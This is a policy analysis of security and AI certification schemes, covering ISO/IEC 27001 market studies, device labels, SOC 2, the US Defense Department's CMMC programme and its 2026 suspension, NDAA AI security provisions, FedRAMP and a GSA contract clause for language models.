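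Deane and colleagues, in *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value*, studied 111 public announcements of ISO/IEC 27001 certification and found a positive and statistically significant return. Malliouris and Simpson give the size as 0.72 per cent on average over the day of the announcement and the day before, which is 72 million dollars for a company worth 10 billion. *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, a review by Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, cites costs of over 50,000 euros and a preparation time of 6 to 18 months. If the 0.72 per cent is real, investors must infer much more from the news than that the company bought a certificate.

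However, Özmen and colleagues describe two studies that found no significant gain, one of 32 US companies and one of 25 certified companies in Europe and the United States. These samples may be too small to detect one. Suppose a typical share moves by about 2.8 per cent over two days for reasons unrelated to the market or the certificate. The chance error in an average over *n* companies is then 2.8/√*n*, or about 0.5 percentage points for 32 companies and 0.27 for 111. A true gain of 0.72 points would usually be significant in a sample of 111 companies, but would usually be missed in a sample of 32.

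*The stock market impact of information security investments* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) reports significant negative returns from 76 certifications, a result that a small sample doesn't explain. The companies came from 24 countries, and only nine of the certifications were in the United States, whereas Deane and colleagues looked only at US announcements. Deane and colleagues also relied on news that companies had chosen to publicise, while Malliouris and Simpson started from the award of the certificate, which some investors may not have noticed.

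Malliouris and Simpson offer several reasons why investors might dislike news of a certificate. The company must keep spending to maintain its security system and renew the certificate. Investors may also take the certificate as a sign of a past breach, since companies that have suffered one are more likely to invest in security the following year. They also cite research in which announcements of security spending lowered share prices unless a security incident had come first, which suggests that investors approve of spending when they can see the need for it.

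The same study found positive returns after 145 awards of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that covers only five basic areas, such as firewalls and software updates. Cyber Essentials is far less demanding than ISO/IEC 27001, but many British government departments require it of their suppliers. Investors may have valued access to government contracts rather than better security.

Accounting figures are positive, unlike the share-price result. Özmen and colleagues report that a study of 143 US-listed companies linked ISO/IEC 27001 certification to higher profitability and labour productivity, and to better sales, especially for international companies. But companies that are winning large foreign customers also tend to be asked for a certificate, so growth may lead to certification as well as the reverse.

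Özmen and colleagues found that 35 of 97 Finnish information and communication technology companies held ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, and that these companies differed widely in how they used them. Some mentioned the certificate only on their websites, while others also mentioned it in annual reports or press releases. The evidence on whether ISO/IEC 27001 raises a company's value is unsettled, so it is not a firm basis for expecting its newer counterpart, ISO/IEC 42001, to do so.

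### Labels on connected devices

Shoppers buying a baby camera or a smart lock know less about security than a hospital's purchasing department and won't read an audit report, so governments have tried security labels similar to the energy ratings on refrigerators.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched its labelling scheme for devices in 2020, with four levels. For the first two, the maker declares that the device meets requirements such as having no universal default password and receiving security updates. At the third level a laboratory also analyses the device's software for known weaknesses, and at the fourth it tries to break in. Wi-Fi routers sold in Singapore must reach at least the first level. Finland, Germany and South Korea have agreed to recognise the scheme, which makes the label worth more to an exporter.

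The levels fit Spence's condition fairly well. A careless maker can cheaply declare that its camera has no default password, but anyone who opens the box can expose a false claim. Hidden flaws are harder for outsiders to find, and at the higher levels a laboratory is paid to look for them.

The American counterpart, the US Cyber Trust Mark, has had a much harder start. The Federal Communications Commission approved the voluntary programme in March 2024, using criteria from NIST. It has a single mark without levels, with a code that shoppers can scan for details. The commission chose the testing company UL Solutions as lead administrator, then opened an inquiry in 2025 into the company's ties to China. UL Solutions withdrew in December 2025, so the programme entered 2026 without a lead administrator or labelled products in the shops.

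Experiments on security labels usually ask people to choose between descriptions of devices at different prices. Participants tend to prefer the labelled device and to accept a higher price for it. But they are seldom spending their own money, and the experiment shows them the label, which a real shopper may never look at. The results show that people like the idea of a secure device, but they are poor evidence of how much a manufacturer could add to the price.

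A label for AI products would also need to state something as easy to understand as "no default password". The scan reader's label could give the share of bleeds it finds, but it would be much harder to write something that simple for a general assistant.

### SOC 2 and the buyers who ask for it

SOC 2 spread without a law or a government label. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe how large corporate buyers began to demand independent evidence of security when choosing suppliers, and how those suppliers then demanded it of their own. The voluntary report became nearly compulsory for any company that wanted to sell software to large businesses.

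During New York's tech week in June 2026, Scytale used billboards and a truck with an LED screen to tell founders that their prospective customer had just asked for a SOC 2 report they didn't have (Constantin (2026), *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing*). Scytale sells compliance services, so its advertising is weak evidence of how many deals fail for lack of a report.

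The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants writes the criteria for SOC 2 reports. Every report must cover security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether a system handles data completely and accurately). A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions.

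A buyer of AI software can learn from such a report whether former employees lose access to customer data. The report doesn't cover whether the software finds brain bleeds or treats applicants fairly. The category closest to those questions, processing integrity, is optional for the company.

Many buyers don't even read the report. In Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, lawyers at Jackson Lewis warn that purchasing teams may accept a report without checking its scope and take it as proof that the company is secure today. They suggest asking whether the report covers the service on offer, when the auditor did the testing, what the company has changed since, and who the auditor was. A finding of no incidents across dozens or hundreds of companies should also make a buyer curious.

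Their advice responded to a dispute over Delve, a start-up that sold AI-powered help with SOC 2 and privacy compliance. In *Delve*, an anonymous author writing as deepdelver (2026) accused the company of fabricating evidence for its customers and of drafting conclusions for audit firms that approved them without real checks. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the accusations include near-identical audit reports. Delve, which was valued at 300 million dollars, disputes the claims and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. Several clients, including the software companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, said they would move to rivals.

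Inc. and Jackson Lewis treat the accusations as allegations, and nobody has publicly established that they are true. The template defence is plausible for part of a SOC 2 report's contents, because every auditor works from the same criteria. It would not explain identical test results for companies with different systems, if the reports contained any.

Even without fraud, such services can weaken the signal. Software that gathers access logs automatically might cut the careful vendor's cost in the earlier example from 60 to 30, which does no harm. Software that also writes the policies, fills in the evidence and finds a lenient auditor would cut the careless vendor's cost from 250 to about 30 as well, and the buyer would see the same report from both. Jackson Lewis notes that if an attestation is flawed, liability may fall on the organisations that relied on it.

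SOC 2 also shows that once most buyers demand a certificate, having one no longer distinguishes a supplier from its competitors, because they all have one. A supplier without one still loses the sale. Buyers who want to know which certified supplier is best have to read the reports or ask for something else.

### The case for certifying outcomes

In July 2026 the Digital Trust Council published *Closing the AI Trust Gap* by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, which proposes a certificate for results. Following Akerlof, the paper argues that a company that pays for safety teams and outside testing cannot prove that its product is better, so buyers discount everyone's claims equally and the company can't charge more. It argues that publishing the product's weaknesses doesn't solve this, because competitors and plaintiffs can use the disclosure against the company, while a company that stays silent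 avoids that risk.

Their remedy is an independent certificate with several tiers. The lowest would rest on evidence that many companies already produce, such as test results and incident records. Higher tiers would require stronger evidence that the product benefits the people it affects. A hospital might have to show that patients with bleeds were treated sooner. They borrow the tiers from LEED, the American rating system for green buildings, which gives partial credit in several areas and has four levels.

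To show the gap, they rate ten existing instruments. Three of the rows read:

| | Impact | Measurement | Assurance | Life cycle | Market signalling | Credibility | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong | None | Strong | Partial |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Partial | Strong | Strong | None | Strong | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |

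The AI RMF's rating of "None" for market signalling is fair, since NIST issues no certificate that a company could show a customer. The same rating for ISO/IEC 42001 is harder to accept, because accredited bodies issue certificates against it, and the Finnish companies with ISO/IEC 27001 show that businesses use such certificates to advertise. The paper mentions eight dimensions but its table has seven, and the reasons for each score are in a separate annex.

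Only the Digital Trust Label receives a "Strong" rating for market signalling. The Swiss Digital Initiative developed it for digital services, and independent auditors check security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users before a service may display it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues credit it with "documented procurement value" but give no figures for sales, prices or contracts won. A label that the public easily understands may still have little effect on what people buy.

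They also cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners by Nixon and Vromen. Of these, 73 per cent (about 41 people) agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially. Only 27 per cent (about 15) felt their firm had expertise on the subject, and 14 per cent (about 8) rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey fits the claim that investors can't judge AI companies well. It is weaker evidence that they would pay for a certificate, because agreeing that responsible companies do better doesn't commit them to spending anything. Respondents who say they can't assess the risks may also be poor judges of whether responsible companies do better.

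The Council has an interest in certification, so its evidence deserves the same caution as Scytale's. Still, Spence's condition gives some support to its main idea. A careless vendor can write a policy as easily as a careful vendor can, but it would have more trouble producing a record of patients treated sooner. Faking the outcomes becomes hard if the certifier collects them itself.

Outcomes are also harder to attribute. If a hospital installs the scan reader and hires two radiologists in the same month, waiting times might fall because of the new staff. To separate the effects, an assessor would need a comparison, such as similar hospitals without the software, and enough patients to distinguish a real difference from chance. A vendor could also skew the study by offering only its best customers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues say that most of the evidence already exists and needs only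 standardising and checking. That is true for the lowest tier, but the higher tiers depend on measures of benefit, and the paper says that no mature, widely adopted ones exist.

Partial credit is risky too, because excellent documentation can't make up for an unsafe error rate in a medical product the way excellent insulation can make up for poor water efficiency in a green building. The proposal calls for a minimum level of safety, and buyers would need to know that points for transparency can't make up for missing it.

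They admit that certification may change nothing if buyers care more about price, convenience or brand. They propose building the certificate into purchasing rules, investors' checks and insurance prices, and their main example is SOC 2. But a SOC 2 report contains no evidence of benefit to anyone. SOC 2 spread because buyers wanted a document they could demand from every supplier, and the first AI certificate to spread the same way could easily be another report on process.

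## Certification as a condition of defence contracts

SOC 2 spread because thousands of buyers asked for it separately. The US Department of Defense can create the same demand with a single rule. It buys from about 200,000 companies, and if its contracts require a certificate, a supplier without one can't win the work. The department spent almost six years preparing such a rule for cybersecurity, called CMMC. In July 2026 it suspended the main part, four months before the start date. Congress has meanwhile told it to build security rules for AI on the same base.

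### Why the department stopped taking contractors' word

Much of the information the department wants to protect is unclassified. The drawings for a truck's brakes may be, for example, yet an enemy could learn a good deal from enough documents like them. The government calls such material controlled unclassified information if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to safeguard it. Since 2016 the department has required contractors that hold it to meet the 110 requirements of SP 800-171.

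Before it introduced certification, the Department of Defense mostly trusted contractors to meet its cybersecurity requirements. According to its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the final rule that set up the scheme, a company stated in its bid that it met them. If it fell short, it had to write a plan for closing the gaps, but SP 800-171 sets no time limit for carrying out such a plan, so a gap could stay open for years.

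In 2019 the department's Inspector General reported that contractors were not consistently meeting the requirements, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The department had its own inspectors, but by October 2024 they had assessed only 357 companies, including the major prime contractors, which deal with the department directly and pass drawings on to subcontractors. Most of the small machine shops further down the chain had only assessed their own compliance.

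The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 required the department to develop a consistent cybersecurity framework for its suppliers. The first version of CMMC came out in 2020 and drew about 750 public comments. Contractors complained about its complexity and the cost of outside assessments, and small businesses, which make up roughly three quarters of the department's suppliers, were especially worried. The department announced a simpler version in November 2021 and completed the programme's rules in October 2024. The clause that puts CMMC into contracts took effect on 10 November 2025.

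### The levels and who assesses at each

The department's programme managers choose a level for each contract, depending on the information that the contractor will handle.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information that is not public | 15 | The company itself | Every year |
| 2, self-assessed | Controlled unclassified information unrelated to defence | 110 | The company itself | Every three years |
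| 2, certified | Defence-related controlled unclassified information | The same 110 | A private assessment firm | Every three years |
| 3 | The most critical controlled unclassified information | The 110 and 24 more | The department's own inspectors | Every three years |

At every level, a senior company official must affirm each year that the company still meets the requirements. A prime contractor must pass the appropriate requirement on to its subcontractors. Without the required status, a company can't receive a new contract or an extension of an existing one.

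The Cyber AB, a private accreditation body with a no-cost contract with the department, authorises the assessment firms. Government inspectors check each firm's security before it may assess anyone else. Contractors choose their assessor from an online marketplace and pay the fee, so CMMC has the same conflict of interest that distorted the pollution audits in Gujarat. But its requirements are specific enough for a second assessor to repeat most of the checks.

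### Working out a Level 2 score

eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, the official text of the scoring rule, starts every company at 110 points and deducts 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it fails to meet. A five-point requirement is one whose absence could lead to serious exploitation of the network or theft of the information, such as protection against malicious software. The absence of a three-point requirement has a specific and confined effect, and that of a one-point requirement has a limited or indirect one. There is almost no partial credit. A requirement has several objectives, and missing one of them fails the whole requirement. The assessor may not accept drafts as evidence, though a temporary lapse counts as met if the company is already correcting it under a documented plan.

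According to the lists in the rule, a company loses 5 points for each of 42 requirements it doesn't meet, 3 points for each of 14 and 1 point for each of 51. For two others, encryption and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone), it loses 3 or 5 points depending on how much it has done. The remaining requirement is a written security plan, without which the assessor can't complete the assessment. A company that had the plan but met no other requirement would score 110 − (42 × 5) − (14 × 3) − (2 × 5) − 51, or −203.

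Suppose a firm that machines brake parts has these gaps:

- It misses eight one-point requirements, including the limit on wrong passwords, which costs 8 points.
- It encrypts its drawings, but with software that has not passed the federal validation programme, which costs 3.
- It uses multi-factor authentication for administrators and remote users but not for other staff, which costs 3.

A company can win a contract with conditional CMMC status, which requires 80 per cent of the points, or 88 out of 110. A firm that scores 96 but has a 3-point gap in authentication still fails. *CMMC Update* (Snodgrass, 2025) quotes the rule that only one-point gaps may remain open, apart from encryption that works but lacks federal validation. The firm must therefore close the authentication gap before it can receive conditional status.

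With that done, the firm scores 99 and gets conditional status, provided that none of its eight small gaps is also a Level 1 requirement. Its status expires unless it fixes everything else and passes a second assessment within 180 days.

The rule on open gaps matters more than the total score. A firm that fails only the requirement for protection against malicious software scores 105 but does not qualify, while a firm that misses 22 of the smaller requirements can score 88 and still win a contract. An AI scheme that gave partial credit could do the same by refusing a certificate to any scan-reading system below a minimum detection rate, however well it scored on other requirements.

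The point weights used in cybersecurity certification would be harder to copy. Security specialists have studied enough break-ins to say roughly which missing safeguards let attackers in, but nobody has comparable records of which of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories lead to harm when neglected. A scheme owner who gave one subcategory 5 points and another 1 would mostly be guessing.

### Too few assessors

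By December 2025 the Cyber AB had authorised 92 assessment firms, and the scheme had 633 certified assessors. In its 2024 rule, the department estimated that 8,350 medium and large companies would need an outside assessment, with 135 assessments in the first year and 4,452 in the fourth. If 92 firms shared the fourth year's assessments equally, each would complete about 48, or nearly one a week. The 8,350 does not include small businesses that would also need an assessment.

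In March 2026 GAO criticised the department for having no documented plan for the risk that private firms couldn't keep up. Officials said such factors were outside their control and that they could waive the assessment requirement if necessary. GAO objected that frequent waivers would undermine the scheme's purpose of verifying contractors' claims.

GAO also noted that CMMC still used revision 2 of SP 800-171, from 2020, although NIST had issued revision 3 in May 2024. Even after the department adopts a new revision, the bodies that train and examine assessors might need up to a year to update their materials. Certification against version 1.0 of the AI RMF is likely to face a similar delay when NIST publishes the next version.

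### The suspension of July 2026

The department planned to introduce CMMC in four phases over three years. Phase I, which began in November 2025, relies mainly on self-assessment. Phase II was to start on 10 November 2026 and would have made an outside assessment a condition of award for contractors handling controlled unclassified information.

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase II. In one of two memoranda, it wrote that CMMC imposed "significant and often prohibitive burdens" on contractors, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026), written for the department, reports that its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also acknowledged that there were too few assessors to do the work by November.

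The figures cited in the debate about cost cover different things. The department's estimates, published in 2021, covered only the assessment and ran from $4,042 to $117,768 per company, depending on the type of assessment. The Small Business Administration, the federal agency that supports small firms, cited compliance costs approaching $600,000 for a single business and said that more than 100,000 small businesses were affected. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company called SmartCert, told a House hearing on 18 November that the company had received a quote of just under $200,000. The quote came to nearly $40,000 per employee and covered preparation, the assessor's fee and any repairs needed to pass.

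Much of the difference between the department's estimates and the higher figures is probably the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, which these contractors have been obliged to meet since 2016. A firm that already met them, as it claimed, would pay mainly to prove it. Some of the extra money goes on paperwork that only an assessor would read. But if the suspension saves a company several hundred thousand dollars, the most likely reason is that the company was not meeting the requirements, which the suspension did not lift.

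Contractors must still implement SP 800-171, post their scores, affirm compliance every year and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. According to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026), the department would enforce these requirements through self-assessments and selected government assessments, using a list of ten basic standards as a practical benchmark. Under a memorandum of 3 September, contracting officers are to remove requirements for outside assessment.

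### The argument over reform

The department gave a task force 60 days to review the whole programme and asked contractors for their views. Although the programme began in 2020, the department was still asking basic questions, including which controls best protect information in practice, which cost the most for little gain, and whether self-assessments improve security at all.

The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses on CMMC reform, totalling over 10,000 pages. Davies said that more than half supported the pause and some degree of reform, according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026). The people most likely to reply were those who paid for assessments or sold them, so the count is a poor measure of whether the scheme was worthwhile.

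Davies's main criticism was that "compliance doesn't equal security". An assessment shows a company's position on one day, but attackers constantly change their methods, so she wants continuous checks. She also objected that CMMC protects data but does not cover the machines on a production line, which attackers could stop. Both points have merit, and the first applies even more strongly to AI systems. But a self-assessment every three years is also a check on one day, so until the department has continuous checks, the suspension has removed the outside assessor without fixing that weakness.

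In August, Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026) that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB, in its *Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden RFI*, defends assessment by private firms but accepts that the scheme has duplicate paperwork and that assessors interpret the requirements inconsistently. Assessment firms asked Davies how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules, and she conceded that it still had to work that out. The firms have a commercial interest in the question, but the Inspector General's 2019 finding that self-attestation was inadequate supports their concern.

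Small contractors at the November hearing were more interested in reducing the number of companies that need the assessments than in abolishing them. They said officials are inconsistent in marking information as controlled, so a company may have to secure a whole package of documents when only a few pages need it. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a machining firm in Georgia, said she can't just send a heat-treatment shop a redacted drawing, because the shop needs the manufacturing details. Lattie told the subcommittee that the task force had concluded that clearer marking would do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

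Private companies have continued to want the certificate since the government paused its own requirement. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports a summer survey in which 78.2 per cent of defence contractors said they were still working towards certification or already had it at Level 2. Only 23.3 per cent of prime contractors were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors, and another 39.5 per cent had not decided. Redspin, which ran the survey, has an interest in the results because it assesses companies for CMMC. If the results are roughly right, some subcontractors will need a certificate to satisfy a prime contractor even though the department no longer asks for it.

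The task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps in October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The pause was still in force during the November hearing, and news coverage up to early December reported no replacement for Phase II.

### When a self-attestation is untrue

With outside assessments suspended, the main deterrent to a false statement is the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. If a senior official affirms compliance and the statement is false, the company can owe three times the government's losses and a penalty for each claim for payment. The law covers not only deliberate lies but also deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, which could include signing the form without asking the IT staff whether it was correct. Employees and other insiders can sue on the government's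 behalf and keep a share of the money.

On 3 November 2026 the Department of Justice announced a $13 million settlement with two related aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the allegations covered claims for payment from January 2018 to October 2024. The companies allegedly lacked security plans for much of that time, stored engineering documents with a cloud provider without ensuring that it met the required standard, and submitted inaccurate assessments. The government did not allege an intrusion. Holland & Knight mentions two earlier settlements over false scores, for $4.6 million and $875,000.

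Whether such sums deter a company depends on its chance of being caught. Suppose it could save $200,000 by affirming a score it hasn't earned. If exposure would cost it $4.6 million, a 5 per cent chance of exposure means an expected loss of $230,000, which is more than it would save. If exposure would cost $875,000, the chance would have to be about 23 per cent to deter it. A five-person firm has few employees who might report it, and the government may not think a small contract worth a lawsuit.

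The law also works slowly. The failures alleged against ILC went on for almost seven years, whereas an assessor who visits before the award can find a missing safeguard in time for the company to install it. Holland & Knight argues that the suspension has increased contractors' legal risk, because a company that relies on its own assessment has no record from an outside assessor to support it.

The False Claims Act would be a much weaker deterrent to false self-attestation with the AI RMF than with cybersecurity. A prosecutor can prove that a company had no security plan in 2019, but would have to win an argument about what "transparent" means to prove that its AI policies were not transparent. The framework also lets each company set its own risk tolerance, so it would be hard to show that a company had falsely claimed to stay within it.

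### Sections 1512 and 1513

The first AI requirements for defence contractors are likely to concern security. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, tells the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI that the department acquires (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework must cover insider threats and risks such as poisoned training data, model tampering and the theft of systems or data. It must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Protection should be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause, and the strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, should be close to those for national security systems.

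The department must then change its contract rules, or take similar action, so that companies which develop, deploy, store or host such AI follow the framework. As far as feasible, the framework must draw on NIST's SP 800 series and extend existing schemes, including CMMC, which the act names. NIST's planned overlays for AI would be an obvious source.

Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) predicts that the department's buying power could make the framework a de facto standard for the wider market. That depends partly on what happens to CMMC. Section 1513 requires contractors to follow the framework but doesn't require outside assessments. While Phase II is suspended, extending CMMC would mostly mean more self-assessment.

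The framework's scope is broad enough to repeat the problems with marking. It covers the AI system and "all associated components", including source code, model weights, training data and the software used to evaluate the system's trustworthiness. A small firm that stores labelled images for a larger contractor might have to meet the same rules as the company that trains the model. However, under the act, requirements should be narrowly tailored to each company's task as far as practicable.

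Congress set no deadline for the framework and required only a status update within 180 days, which Crowell & Moring dates to 16 June 2026. CMMC took nearly six years from its founding act to its first contract clause, and at that pace the AI rules would arrive in late 2031. The department must also weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development, so opponents of strict requirements can cite the law when they make the kind of argument that stopped Phase II.

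U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) deals with the department's own practices. It required a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days and a report on current practices by 31 August 2026. The report had to identify gaps, assess the risk from AI software that staff use without authorisation, and examine how well the department's policies match industry frameworks. Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion article from August, pointed out that the deadline fell during the CMMC review, so the findings could feed into whatever replaced Phase II. The June update and the August report go to congressional committees. The act doesn't require the department to publish either, so contractors may not learn what they contain until the department proposes new rules.

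The next annual act could change these provisions, but it was still a bill in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and will take over the armed services committees in January 2027.

Even if the department carries out Section 1513 in full, the result will cover only a small part of the AI RMF. Suppose the Army buys a model that predicts when helicopter parts will fail, and the vendor trained it on aircraft that flew in a mild climate. In a desert, where sand wears out the engines faster, its predictions could be badly wrong. Section 1513 would apply if an enemy had corrupted the training data, but not if the data was merely unsuitable. The AI RMF addresses that problem in subcategory MEASURE 2.3, which calls for test conditions similar to those of deployment. Section 1513 would require the vendor to protect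 its evaluation software from theft and tampering, but not to achieve any particular evaluation result.

Other parts of the act go further. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes Section 1533, which creates a team to develop a department-wide method for assessing AI models. The method is to include standards for performance, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the department's ethical principles for AI. Section 6603 calls for testing standards for common uses of AI in the intelligence agencies. The qualities to be evaluated include safety, fairness, transparency and accountability, which are close to several of the AI RMF's seven characteristics. Neither provision, as the report describes them, creates a certificate that a vendor could show to other buyers.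 The helicopter model might therefore have to pass a test of its predictions before the Army bought it, and an airline considering the same product would have to evaluate it from scratch.

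## Civilian government purchasing and AI assurance

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) helps federal agencies avoid repeating one another's evaluations, but it covers only the security of cloud services, which run on the supplier's computers and reach users over the internet. The program dates from 2011, and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, runs it. Most commercial AI assistants are cloud services, so a company that wants to sell one to a federal agency usually has to go through FedRAMP.

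### FedRAMP as a gate

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that drafts replies to veterans who write in about their benefits. Under the traditional FedRAMP process, the company writes a security plan explaining how it meets a set of controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. The set is larger for services where a breach could do more harm. An independent assessor tests the controls and tries to break into the service. A federal agency then reads the results and decides whether to authorise the service, and other agencies can use the same file.

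Agencies save work by reusing each other's assessments. If 20 agencies each assessed the same 50 services, they would carry out 1,000 assessments, but they would need only 50 if they shared the results. Since 2022, federal law has required agencies to presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate. Each agency still signs its own authorisation, and it can ask for more if it can show a need. The supplier chooses and pays the assessor, as in CMMC, but the security staff of any agency that reuses the assessment can check the assessor's work.

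After approval, the traditional rules require the supplier to scan its systems for known weaknesses every month and send agencies the results with a dated plan for repairs. The supplier normally has 30 days to fix a high-risk weakness, and an assessor retests some of the controls every year. Scanning works because public databases list known software weaknesses, but nobody keeps a comparable list of the wrong answers an AI assistant might give.

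In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a redesign that replaces much of the written description with evidence that software can collect and check. For example, a supplier would provide a record from its login system showing which accounts use a second proof of identity, rather than a paragraph stating that its staff do. That August, GSA said it would give priority under 20x to AI assistants meant for everyday use by federal employees. *Vanta's Cloud Offering Achieves FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Vanta, which sells compliance software, had earned one of the new certifications for a platform that uses AI agents.

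For the benefits assistant, FedRAMP would establish whether the company encrypts veterans' letters, which of its employees can read them, whether it keeps each agency's data separate, and how quickly it fixes its software. If the assistant gave one veteran in fifty the wrong deadline for an appeal, the service could still keep its authorisation for years, because a wrong deadline isn't a security failure. FedRAMP covers "secure and resilient" well and "privacy-enhanced" in part, out of the AI RMF's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It leaves accuracy and fairness to the agency that buys the product.

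### The GSA contract clause

On 28 September 2026, GSA issued GSAR 552.239-7001, a contract clause written specifically for language models, with a title that begins "Basic Safeguarding of Data". GSA issued it as a class deviation, a standing departure from its own purchasing regulations that takes effect without formal rulemaking. According to Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause remains policy until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a regulation after public comment. It has applied to new GSA solicitations since 19 October, and contracting officers, the officials who sign and manage contracts, can add it to existing ones.

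The first draft was much broader. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have put the clause into every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the March draft also prohibited AI components made or controlled by foreign companies. After suppliers objected, GSA dropped that ban in June and narrowed the rest in September.

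The final clause applies only if the government is buying a system in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The benefits assistant meets both conditions. An accounting firm's use of a chatbot to draft its own invoices doesn't, and neither does a mapping program with a minor AI help function. In such cases the clause is automatically deleted from the contract unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

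#### How the clause uses the AI RMF

Several companies may contribute to one AI product, so GSA had to decide which of them the clause should cover. The June draft defined four roles, such as developer and integrator, and gave each its own duties. The final version instead borrows descriptions of AI work from Appendix A of the AI RMF. The prime contractor must pass the requirements on to any subcontractor that handles government data while performing design, development, deployment, or operation and monitoring, as the appendix describes them.

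Applied to some imaginary suppliers of the benefits assistant, the test would probably give these results:

| Supplier | Does an Appendix A task | Handles government data | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company whose model answers each request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consultant who tunes the assistant on past replies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Firm that labelled public web pages to train the model | Yes | No | No |
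| Printer that posts the finished letters | No | Yes | No |

Nvidia had argued for this approach during the summer's consultation. Will quotes its chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

The clause therefore cites the framework without requiring anyone to follow it. Appendix A supplies terms for describing who does what. The framework's recommendations are in its Core, and Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), a guide for contractors, lists no duty to carry them out. The company selling the benefits assistant could meet the clause without making the comparison that MEASURE 2.3 recommends between test conditions and conditions of use. It would be false for the company to advertise its GSA contract as proof that it follows the AI RMF.

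Borrowing NIST's vocabulary saved GSA from writing its own, but it created two problems. Mondaq notes that the final text still refers to the four roles from June but no longer defines them. The text also refers to version 1.0 of the framework, which NIST is revising. If the next version divides the work differently, contractors will have to keep the old appendix to find out whom the clause covers.

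#### Existing certificates as evidence

The prime contractor must make its best efforts to check that these subcontractors can handle government data safely. According to Legal 500, it can show this with the subcontractors' own attestations and existing assurance material, such as FedRAMP, audit or certification documents. A SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would seem to qualify.

MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that government data must generally stay on agreed premises or within FedRAMP-authorised services unless the contracting officer consents in writing. A report already submitted under FedRAMP can also serve as notice of an incident if it contains substantially the same information and the contracting officer receives it at the same time.

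Accepting existing documents spares suppliers another audit. It also lets them submit either a self-attestation or an independent assessment, although the two give very different assurance. A careful prime contractor could accept a signed statement from the consultant and insist on an audit report from the company that receives every letter, but the published summaries mention no requirement to do so.

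#### Notice of changes and incidents

The clause also deals with the silent model updates that can make a certificate out of date. A contractor must tell the government about them within fixed periods:

| Event | Notice to the government |
|---|---|
| A material change, such as adding or replacing a model | 30 calendar days beforehand, in writing |
| The model's supplier decides to retire it | 5 business days after the supplier's notice |
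| A change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards, or makes answers less accurate | Within 7 calendar days |
| A material violation of the clause | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| An incident that may affect government data in the model | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates until resolved |

GSA's buying power helps small vendors get promises they could not get alone, because a vendor can tell the model's supplier that it needs advance notice to keep the contract. Legal 500 advises contractors to write these duties into their supply agreements, because they remain responsible even when they don't control the model.

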